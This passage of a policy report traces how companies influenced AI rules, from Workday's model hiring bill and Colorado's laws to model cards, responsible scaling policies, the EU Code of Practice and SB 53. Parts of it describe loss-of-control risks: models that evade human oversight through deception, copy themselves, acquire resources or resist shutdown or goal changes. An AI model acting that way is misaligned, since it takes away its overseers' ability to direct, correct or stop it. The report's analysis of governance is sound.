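A standards committee then asks for contributions on transparency. The company already has a document to submit, while a charity for older workers has none. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that "those who already have a policy can set the frame". If the committee adopts the two-page card and the Commission approves the standard, a regulator will presume that a company with such a card has been transparent enough, even though legislators will never have voted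 on whether error rates for older applicants could stay secret.

The Act makes this outcome harder but does not rule it out. Providers must tell customers the system's accuracy, among other things, but they have to report its performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate".

Research inside companies supports the part of the theory about procedures. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. These employees could often get a product changed by presenting a problem as one of legal compliance or product quality, but had much more trouble with concerns that fitted neither category. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, recommends that regulators put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance.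 Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so the recommendation comes partly from employees of an AI vendor.

The theory also requires regulators to accept what companies offer, and in the best-documented European case the Commission refused. According to one of Corporate Europe Observatory's anonymous sources, large American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to be the AI Act's standard on quality management. The Commission ruled it unsuitable because ISO's concept of risk and the aims of its management system differed from the Act's. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, explained that 42001 concerns an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act concerns products. The committee went through the text line by line and departed from it where necessary. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

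Some critics do not want to rely on the Commission to catch such problems at the end. In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Karen Yeung and co-author Shaw want the Commission to take charge of politically contested digital standards through "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The AI Act allows this, but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so unless the committee's standards proved inadequate.

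### Can a standard limit dangerous capabilities?

A duty about dangerous capabilities would need to name a capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and specify a test for it. It would also need a threshold and a consequence for crossing it, such as a ban on release. Technical standards could include such requirements, since toy standards already limit flammability and restrict chemicals.

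The vocabulary of risk management included catastrophe well before companies began publishing lists of AI principles. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment includes a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organisations or society. In its 2023 framework, NIST advises that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" where catastrophic risks are present. But the framework sets no test or threshold and leaves the developer to decide what counts as unacceptable.

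Measurement is a practical obstacle. NIST acknowledged in the framework that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risks. The problem affects even familiar subjects such as bias. In the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport wrote "help welcomed" beside the clause on measures of bias in the EU's draft bias standard. He leads the working group responsible for the standard.

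NIST came closer to addressing dangerous capabilities in its July 2024 profile for generative AI, which applies the framework to that technology. The profile covers 12 risks and suggests about 200 actions, arranged under the framework's four functions. The risks include easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and help with cyberattacks, alongside bias, privacy and false information. NIST thus added weapons risks to its responsible AI guidance without changing the framework's structure.

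Loss of control received less coverage. NIST limited the profile to risks with existing evidence and set aside speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The April 2024 draft included misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems under the heading "human-AI configuration". The final version removed these and describes the risk as people's mistakes in dealing with AI, such as trusting it too much or becoming emotionally attached to it. As with the concept paper, the reason for the deletion is unclear.

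When NIST asked for advice on carrying out President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Microsoft called for more detailed guidance on red teaming and evaluation, with links to the framework where appropriate. NIST's US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, drafted separate guidance on the misuse of powerful models in 2024 and revised it in January 2025. This voluntary guidance advised developers to assess and manage the risk that a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks before deploying it.

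The next request to revise NIST's main AI framework came in July 2025, when the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

The European Commission's request to JTC 21 for AI Act standards covers only high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, so the committee could not have included limits on dangerous capabilities. The EU dealt with the most capable general-purpose models through a separate code of practice.

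## Did companies write the language of US state AI laws?

A company can send a US state lawmaker a finished bill, and the legislature can pass it into law within months. The best-documented attempts by companies to shape state AI laws are Microsoft's on facial recognition and Workday's on software that helps decide who gets hired.

### Washington's facial recognition law

In December 2018 Microsoft announced six principles for facial recognition: fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. Its president, Brad Smith, also asked legislators to regulate the technology and described what a law should contain. The senate of Washington, Microsoft's home state, approved a bill to regulate facial recognition by 30 votes to 18, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Senate passes Nguyen bill to regulate facial recognition technology*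 (2020), and Governor Jay Inslee signed it on 31 March 2020.

The law applies to state and local agencies, including the police. Officers need a warrant or court order for ongoing surveillance or real-time identification, with some exceptions. Agencies may not use the technology for significant decisions without "meaningful human review", and suppliers must let outsiders test their software for accuracy and bias, according to ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*. Smith had asked for all three rules in 2018 and had used the phrase "meaningful human review". He had also wanted businesses to tell customers when they used facial recognition, but the Washington law does not cover this.

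The bill's main sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, was a senior program manager at Microsoft, ETCentric reports. Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law* also identifies him as a Microsoft employee. Washington's legislature sits for only part of the year, so many members have other jobs. Smith praised the law as "an early and important model" in a blog post that mentioned Nguyen's job only near the end, according to Input's *A Microsoft employee penned Washington's sketchy facial recognition law*.

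Three matching rules, a shared phrase and Nguyen's job together make Microsoft a likely source for the law, though the job alone would be weak evidence. This is not proof, because no draft from Microsoft has surfaced and European data protection authorities had already called for human review to be "meaningful", so that word could have come from them.

Microsoft's proposals competed with a stricter approach. In 2019 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) backed a rival bill in Washington State. A Microsoft attorney told a committee that the rival bill would block beneficial government uses, according to Biometric Update's *Duelling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*. That January, the researcher Joy Buolamwini asked Smith to support a moratorium on police use, and he declined.

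Rules on testing and human review are meant for agencies that will keep using facial recognition, but the ACLU wanted legislators to consider whether agencies should use it at all. In its *ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law*, the ACLU of Washington objected that the state's law permitted "racially biased face surveillance technology". An association of sheriffs and police chiefs opposed the law for nearly the opposite reason. Inside Privacy's *Washington enacts new facial recognition law* reports that the governor vetoed a task force that would have studied possible abuses, because the budget had no money for it.

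The Washington law may therefore be narrow in a way that suited Microsoft. But lawmakers were choosing between restricting a surveillance tool and stopping its use, and loss of control over AI was not part of that choice.

### What Workday did in each state

Workday's campaign reached more states than Microsoft's. The Record found language close to Workday's confidential model bill in bills from six states, all limited to tools that someone had built or modified to be a "controlling factor" in a decision. The company's contact with lawmakers varied a good deal from state to state, according to The Record:

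- **California:** Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930, the successor to AB 331, in February 2024. Her press release quoted Workday's lobbyist Chandler Morse, who said the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development".
- **Connecticut:** Workday sent its draft to Senator James Maroney, who considered its ideas. A Workday executive also gave a presentation to a group of legislators from several states that Maroney had convened.
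- **Washington:** Representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked on his bill with Workday and other technology companies, and had spoken to a California legislator.
- **Illinois and Rhode Island:** Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in either state.
- **New York:** The bill's sponsor did not answer The Record's questions.

Lawmakers or Workday confirmed direct contact with each other in three of the six states. In the others, drafters could have copied a bill from another state without dealing with Workday. Lobbying did not reliably produce a bill. Morse testified in Maryland in October 2023, but no Maryland legislator had introduced one when The Record published its article.

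Workday had a lot at stake in how these laws defined a hiring tool. Nearly a quarter of US job applications go through its platform, according to *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level* (2024), slides that Laufer, a company policy manager, prepared for state legislators. A job applicant, Derek Mobley, was also suing Workday over more than 100 rejections, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday said the suit had no merit.

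### The argument over the "controlling factor" clause

Workday had already publicly defended the idea behind the clause. Its June 2023 policy paper, *Towards Trusted Innovation*, argues that a tool that replaces human decisions is riskier than one that informs them. An automated tool can make far more decisions, and faster, without a person's judgment.

Critics doubted that people using a tool as an aid would exercise much judgment. Scherer (2024), in *Washingtonians Deserve Better Than HB 1951*, told Washington legislators that people frequently defer to a system's recommendations even when they know nothing about its accuracy. A company could call the output a "recommendation" and have an employee approve it every time. It would then only have to show that the tool was not designed to make final decisions, even if employers used it that way. Because the bill did not require employers to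 tell applicants about the software, rejected applicants would have had little chance of proving otherwise.

Scherer also pointed out that the clause required more than existing discrimination law does. An employer breaks that law if race or sex was a "motivating factor" in a decision, even when other factors contributed. HB 1951 would not have covered a tool that contributed to a decision without controlling it.

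Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read "controlling factor" more broadly. Their 2023 analysis of AB 331 treated a tool as a controlling factor if a significantly different output would have led to a different decision. They gave the example of a credit score that could outweigh everything else in a mortgage application. A recommendation that an employee always approves would also count, because changing the recommendation would change the decision.

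But the bill also required that someone had "specifically developed and marketed" or modified the tool for that role. This requirement is the stronger reason to call the clause a loophole, because a vendor controls its own marketing. A court might still have looked past the marketing, but a company could have treated itself as exempt until someone sued.

Experience in New York City supported the critics. The city's law on AI hiring tools also covers only tools that have a dominant effect on the decision. In testimony that April, Scherer (2024) cited a study by researchers at Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society, which found that few companies were carrying out the audits or making the disclosures the law requires. The narrow definition may not be the only reason, since some employers may have ignored the law.

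### Who used the idea first

The idea behind the clause was also in official use in New York City before AB 331. City officials revised their draft rules in late 2022 so that a tool counted only if an employer relied on it alone, gave it more weight than any other criterion or used it to overrule other conclusions. Workday (2023) applauded the changes, including the new definition, in January.

Two months later, AB 331 contained the words "controlling factor". In its June 2023 paper, Workday called AB 331 "a promising benchmark for AI regulation" because of this distinction, and said that New York City took a similar approach. One would expect this praise if Workday had found the wording in the bill and liked it, but the company might also have written it after quietly supplying the wording. Workday was not among the four registered supporters of AB 331 in April 2023, which slightly favours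 the first explanation.

The bills also use wording from official sources. They define artificial intelligence almost exactly as the OECD did in 2019. California's AB 331 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Automated Decision Tools Act* (2024) both require companies to "map, measure, manage, and govern" the risk of discrimination, which are the four functions in NIST's framework. Workday was urging governments to adopt that framework, so legislators could have taken the verbs from either NIST or Workday.

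One definition resembles Microsoft's list of AI principles. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1951* (2023) defines "ethical artificial intelligence" as tools whose makers and users try to reduce unlawful bias, run them "reliably, safely, and consistently", protect privacy and data security, prioritize transparency, and promote individual rights. It pairs reliability with safety and privacy with security, as Microsoft's list does. Microsoft testified at a hearing on AI in Washington in December 2023, the month Shavers filed the bill. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, but any of the companies Shavers consulted could have suggested the list.

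Industry's clearest effect on the California bill was on the right to sue, not on vocabulary. AB 331 would have let people sue from 2026, and a coalition of business groups objected in a letter. *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again* (Eric He, 2024) reports that the 2024 version dropped this right, one of several changes the letter had suggested. The Illinois bill, introduced a week before California's, would by contrast have let people sue from 2027, although Cody Venzke of the ACLU told The Record that Workday's draft gave workers no such right. Illinois legislators could therefore use the shared definitions and still reject the rest of the package.

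None of the six bills became law. Washington's got no further than its January hearing (LegiScan, *Legislative Research*). Connecticut's got furthest, passing the state senate 24 to 12 (StateScoop, *Connecticut Senate passes unique bill on private sector AI use*), but it failed in the house.

### Testing 1,804 bills against three templates

The Record's reporter had started with Workday's draft and looked for similar bills. In a joint study by the ACLU and Brown University, Pham and colleagues compared that draft and two others with a much larger set of 240 federal and 1,564 state bills that contained terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "facial recognition". They excluded budget bills and bills from Puerto Rico, which are generally in Spanish.

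They also shortened the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words, keeping the opening and the passages around the search terms, which left an average of 23% of each bill's words. A bill counted as highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80% or more against it.

Part of the disputed clause shows how the scoring works. Workday's draft, as quoted by The Record, describes a tool as one "specifically modified to be the controlling factor in making a consequential decision". The Illinois bill's wording is "specifically modified to, make, or be a controlling factor in making, consequential decisions".

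Workday's version has 85 characters and the Illinois version has 93. Turning the first into the second takes 5 deletions and 13 insertions. These 18 edits are about 10% of the two passages' combined 178 characters, so the passages are about 90% alike. Pham and colleagues used a variant of this measure that compares the shorter passage with the best-matching stretch of equal length in the longer one. That gives about 86%, which still counts as a match.

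However, the Illinois wording is identical to that in AB 331, so the software would count this sentence as a match with Workday even if Illinois had copied it from California. It would also count any definition that both Workday and a legislature had taken from the OECD. Requiring ten matching sentences makes coincidence very unlikely, but it cannot show who copied whom.

| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | Where the matching bills were introduced |
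|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Congress (5), Illinois (2), Massachusetts (2), New York (2), Washington (1) |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | Illinois (3), California (2), New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington (1 each) |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah (1 each) |

The template from the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group, matched more bills than Workday's, including five in Congress, where Workday's matched none. One of the five, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, follows the template almost sentence by sentence but leaves out its section on data security. The ACLU, which published the study, had endorsed that bill. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the Lawyers' Committee's template is longer and has more sentences that could match.

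Pham and colleagues could not explain why three bills from 2023 matched Workday's draft. They suggested that the company might have shared its text privately by then or based it on those bills. Similarly, four bills from 2023 matched the Lawyers' Committee's template, which it released only in December of that year, so it had probably drawn on some of them. Organisations that write model bills evidently also take language from legislatures.

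Connecticut's bill fell short of the threshold even though its sponsor had Workday's draft. The study doesn't explain why, but the bill's text suggests two possible reasons. Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2024) keeps "controlling factor" but replaces "specifically modified" with "intentionally and substantially modified", so its drafters were rewriting the language they used. The bill is also 59 pages long, so the researchers would have shortened it before the comparison and may have lost matching sentences.

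Broader criteria give a higher count. CWA's *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), from an American communications workers' union, counts at least 11 states with "Workday bills", citing a presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology. The union includes Colorado, where Pham and colleagues found no match.

Only one bill from early 2025 matched Workday's draft, down from five in 2024. Pham and colleagues think press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed to the drop. The 2025 figure covers less than four months, but many state legislatures receive most of their bills early in the year. By then, Colorado had also passed an AI law with different wording, which gave legislators a new model. Connecticut's drafters switched to Colorado's phrase, "substantial factor", in *Committee Bill No. 2* (2025).

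Workday's draft played a small part in the legislation as a whole, according to the study's topic counts. The researchers used software to group words that tend to occur together into 12 topics, then sorted the topics by hand into seven clusters. A bill could belong to more than one cluster.

| Cluster | Bills |
|---|---|
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 542 |
| AI task forces | 531 |
| Education | 335 |
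| Consumer protection and system regulation | 319 |
| Health | 189 |
| Law enforcement | 144 |
| Social media safety | 106 |

Bills on automated decisions fall mainly in the consumer protection cluster. Even if all nine bills that matched Workday's draft were in that cluster, they would make up less than 3% of it. Workday's draft also wasn't the reason such bills were about discrimination. A legislator who used the Lawyers' Committee's template instead would still have had a civil rights bill, with no obvious place for loss of control.

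### From "controlling factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado was the first state to pass a broad law on AI in decisions about people's lives, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. Like the bills in The Record's article, it applies to consequential decisions, divides duties between developers and "deployers" (the organisations that use a system), and relies on impact assessments. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, belonged to Maroney's group of legislators and drew on Connecticut's bill. Some of Workday's ideas most plausibly reached a binding law by this route.

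Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) does not include the clause that Workday cared about. It covers a system that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one, meaning that the AI system generates something that assists in making the decision and can alter its outcome. Scherer had proposed in April 2024 that such laws should cover any tool that "makes, or assists in making," a decision. Colorado's definition is closer to this proposal than to Workday's clause, although no available record credits Scherer with the wording.

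The longest recognisable borrowing in Colorado's act comes from the EU's AI Act. Colorado's act exempts systems that "perform a narrow procedural task" or that "detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns" without replacing human assessment. Both exemptions follow Article 6 of the EU act nearly word for word.

BSA, a software trade association whose members include Workday, marked up a copy of Colorado's act with the changes it wanted (BSA, 2024). It proposed defining high-risk systems as those whose purpose is to make a consequential decision. That would have restored some of what the industry had lost when the phrase "controlling factor" was removed.

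In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before companies had to comply with its main duties. The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated decision-making technology "used to materially influence a consequential decision". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people. Trivial and clerical uses do not count, and the attorney general can further define "materially influence".

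Suppose an employer receives 200 applications for one job and buys software to help review them. The vendor markets it as an aid to recruiters, who make every final decision. Whether a law applies depends on how much influence over the decision the law requires the software to have, and on what the recruiter does.

| Use of the software | "Controlling factor" (AB 331 and similar bills) | "Substantial factor" (Colorado, 2024) | "Materially influence" (Colorado, 2026) |
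|---|---|---|---|
| It scores all the applications, and the recruiter reads only the top 20 | Disputed: the scores eliminate 180 people, but the vendor can argue that it did not design the software for this | Covered | Covered |
| The recruiter reads all 200, makes a choice, checks the scores before confirming it, and changes nothing | Probably not covered | Arguably covered, because the scores could have changed the choice | Probably not covered, because the scores had no effect |
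| It summarises each application without scoring it | Probably not covered | Possibly covered, if the recruiter relies on the summaries | Not covered if it only summarises information for a person to review |

The first row describes the use that worried critics most, and both Colorado laws clearly apply to it. The 2026 threshold is narrower than the 2024 one because it requires an actual effect on the outcome. A rejected applicant may find that effect hard to prove, since only the employer knows how the recruiter used the scores.

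### What Colorado removed and kept

Colorado's new law applies more broadly than it would have with Workday's clause, but it requires much less of companies than the 2024 act did.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | Duty removed; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Internal procedures | Risk management programme, impact assessments and annual reviews | Removed; companies keep records for three years |
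| Notice | Tell people when a system will help to decide | Kept |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal to a person if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Subjects covered | Jobs, education, lending, insurance, housing, health care, government services and legal services | The same, without legal services |
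| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with 60 days to correct most violations until 2030 |

The 2024 act made most of the procedures conditions for a legal presumption. According to Plural's summary of the act, *SB24-205* (2024), a deployer that carried out the listed procedures was presumed to have used reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. When Polis signed the act, he warned that it created a "complex compliance regime", and he later set up a working group to revise it. Companies lobbied hard for changes, and x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the state from enforcing the act. The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless that lawsuit delays it.

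Colorado's changes to its 2024 act do not closely match what Workday wanted. The state removed impact assessments, which Workday had called "a proven accountability tool" and wanted laws to require. Scherer had described the lack of notice to workers and consumers as the biggest problem with the 2024 bills, and Colorado kept its notice requirement. But the companies that lobbied against the act also got rid of the duty to guard against discrimination, even though discrimination was supposedly their safe alternative to harder questions.

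Colorado's rules on human review became more specific. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, and avoid deferring to the software's output, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The reviewer also needs information about the system's inputs and limitations. This resembles the test that California's privacy agency adopted in 2025, and Colorado's new name for the software, "automated decision-making technology", is also the agency's term. The agency is therefore at least as plausible a source for these parts of the law as a company is.

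Colorado also kept the rule that nobody can sue a company for breaking the new law itself. Workday's draft had the same rule, which critics disliked. People can still sue under the state's discrimination laws. In those cases, courts must divide liability between the developer and the employer according to fault, and neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

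## How did company terms for dangerous capabilities become law?

From 2023, some of the terms AI developers used in dealing with loss of control entered official texts in the US, the UK and the EU. Workday's draft and the bills that resembled it had not dealt with that risk. "Model card" and "system card" are types of document, and "red teaming" is a type of test. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable models, and "responsible scaling" to the conditions for developing them.

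### Model cards, system cards and red teaming

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented the idea in January 2019 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups, because a face recognition model with a low average error rate can still fail often on, say, older women with dark skin. A term that starts inside a company doesn't always reflect what its managers want. Mitchell and Gebru had both left Google by February 2021, after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models.

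A system card covers a whole product, including the filters and rules around the model. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 reported that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. By then developers were using cards to report on dangerous capabilities as well as bias.

American military planners used the term "red teaming" during the Cold War for exercises in which colleagues played the enemy, and computer security firms adopted it later. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would red-team their models before release. President Biden's executive order that October defined "AI red-teaming" and required developers of the largest models to give the government their results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

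In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for general models instead of binding rules, with model cards as the main tool, Reuters reported. The final Act went further. Its Annex XI requires developers of the most capable models to document their adversarial testing, and gives red teaming as an example. Model cards appear only in a recital, as something that developers of open-source tools should consider.

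Cards also entered American purchasing rules. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain documentation, such as model, data and system cards, for the AI they buy. The Trump administration's December 2025 guidance on buying language models kept the cards, but partly as evidence that a model is politically neutral.

California went beyond purchasing with SB 53, a law on the most capable models that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Developers must publish a report with each new model, and they can comply by putting the required information in "a system card or model card", according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Every developer must give the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and the largest must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. None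 of them has to report results for different groups of people, the main purpose of the 2019 proposal. A format designed to expose unfairness is now used to report catastrophic risk, the reverse of what critics of company vocabulary would predict.

### What counts as "frontier AI"

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used "frontier AI" for highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, spreading personalised disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. Eight of the 24 authors listed affiliations with AI companies or their research arms, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The first author, Markus Anderljung, worked at GovAI, the research centre that had asked NIST to put more emphasis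 on catastrophic risks.

Some of the wording in Biden's executive order had appeared three months earlier in a paper by Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at AI companies. The paper referred to "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order covered models that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The shared phrase is too long and unusual to be a coincidence, so the order's drafters probably worked from the paper or something closely related to it.

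Companies also promoted a different definition through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The Forum defined frontier models as ones that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (October 2023) defined them as models that can perform "a wide variety of tasks" and "match or exceed the ...". The Forum's definition is the most likely source of the UK wording.

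These definitions can lead to different results for the same model. Suppose a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and two years later much better models exist. It is still a frontier model if the definition is based on danger, but not if it is based on a comparison with the best models available. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terms in the field, warned that a law based on that comparison could leave older but still dangerous models unregulated.

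California avoided both definitions by counting the computing power used in training. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The state took the number, and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", from Biden's order. The EU uses its own term, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure.

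Any fixed computing threshold will become outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for these models expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of part of the code, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the EU's threshold within a few years. California's higher threshold risks missing dangerous models if developers find ways to build them with less computing power. The state's legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies might one day need further legislation.

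### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's written policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models may reach. The idea came from ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became the independent non-profit METR. The team called such a document a "responsible scaling policy", where "scaling" means making models more capable. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with the idea. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the team's own version a week later.

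"Responsible scaling" is therefore only partly a company term, although the people who helped develop it had close ties to AI companies. METR thanked Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, for much of the intellectual content, and Holden Karnofsky for help with "framing and language". Karnofsky had co-founded a large funder of AI safety research and is married to Anthropic's president. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, so the idea had an advocate inside government.

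Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help people make biological weapons. It might proceed as follows:

1. **Name the capability.** The developer decides that the danger is a model that can guide people without specialist training.
2. **Set a threshold.** It decides in advance that the model will be too dangerous to release with ordinary safeguards if it at least doubles the number of untrained people who can produce a workable plan.
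3. **Test for it.** It asks 100 volunteers to write a plan with the model's help and another 100 to use only a search engine, then has biologists mark the plans. Suppose 10 people succeed with the search engine and 30 with the model. The model has tripled the number and passed the threshold.
4. **Apply the safeguards.** The developer must now make the model reliably refuse such requests and protect its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.

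METR advised that a developer that couldn't prevent this kind of misuse should not deploy the model at all, even to its own staff. If it couldn't protect the weights, it should stop developing models with such capabilities until it could. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check whether a company was following its policy.

Loss of control was part of the idea from the beginning. METR's second example was a model that could acquire money or computers, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. METR warned that such a system might be impractical to shut down if even a few people helped it.

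Anthropic's policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The third level covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised not to release such a model if expert red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It contrasted this with a promise only to carry out red teaming, which a company could keep even if it found a serious danger and released the model anyway.

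METR expected voluntary policies to be insufficient and wrote that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It revised that passage in October 2023, after readers worried that it was offering them as a substitute. Politicians were interested in responsible scaling from the start. METR's page linked to a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, both discussing it.

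### From the UK's guidance to the Seoul commitments

Donelan asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They did so on 27 October, the same day the UK government issued guidance recommending nine processes. The first was "responsible capability scaling", which the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) called a new framework that several companies were already putting into action. Six others came from the companies' promises of July 2023, and the government added the remaining two, on monitoring misuse and checking training data.

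The government borrowed explicitly from the companies, but it asked for more than they had promised. It suggested that companies consult outsiders, including public authorities, about their risk thresholds, and tell the government when a model reached one. It also named loss of control among the main risks of frontier AI. The suggestions were voluntary, and the government thought the companies "best placed" to decide which processes suited them.

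In May 2024, at a second summit, held in Seoul, 16 companies jointly promised to publish safety frameworks, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without enough safeguards. If safeguards could not keep a model below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. The commitments define frontier AI almost exactly as the UK did, but they refer only to "severe risks" and don't name loss of control.

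The companies agreed to set their thresholds with "input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping someone build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The EU, California and New York nevertheless let each developer set its own thresholds.

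### The EU's Code of Practice

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the code, like following the EU's technical standards, makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

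The code's safety chapter turns the safety framework into a detailed procedure. A developer must divide each main risk into "systemic risk tiers", defined by measurable model capabilities. It must describe the safeguards for each tier, test its models with methods such as red teaming, and go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. This is METR's structure under different names. The drafters also took account of international approaches, as the Act requires, so the Seoul commitments may have been the immediate source.

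Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication, and resistance to changes in a model's goals. The EU's expert group had described much the same problem in its December 2018 draft but removed the description four months later. The code brought the problem back into an official EU text, using the vocabulary of developers and safety researchers.

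Some companies tried to weaken the code while others negotiated over it. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, reported that the Commission had given a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest draft. They argued that the Commission was measuring success by signatures, which let companies demand changes by threatening not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the code was final, that it would not sign.

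Paul Nemitz had been a director at the Commission and Amin Oueslati worked for The Future Society, a non-profit, so they knew the process well. But they were campaigning for a strict code and did not identify any passage that companies had removed. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the finished chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". CSET's main complaint was secrecy, because companies need to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

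The Commission approved the code in August 2025. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral signed it, but xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Act's duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break them.

Companies have begun to copy the code in turn. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), one developer's policy from August, has the same title as the document the code requires and sorts risks into the code's four categories. A researcher who compared only the later documents could easily mistake the regulators' wording for the company's.

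### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's legislators stated that they based SB 53 on company practice. In the law's opening findings, they wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that some did not report enough. They made the practice compulsory for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and security. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight.

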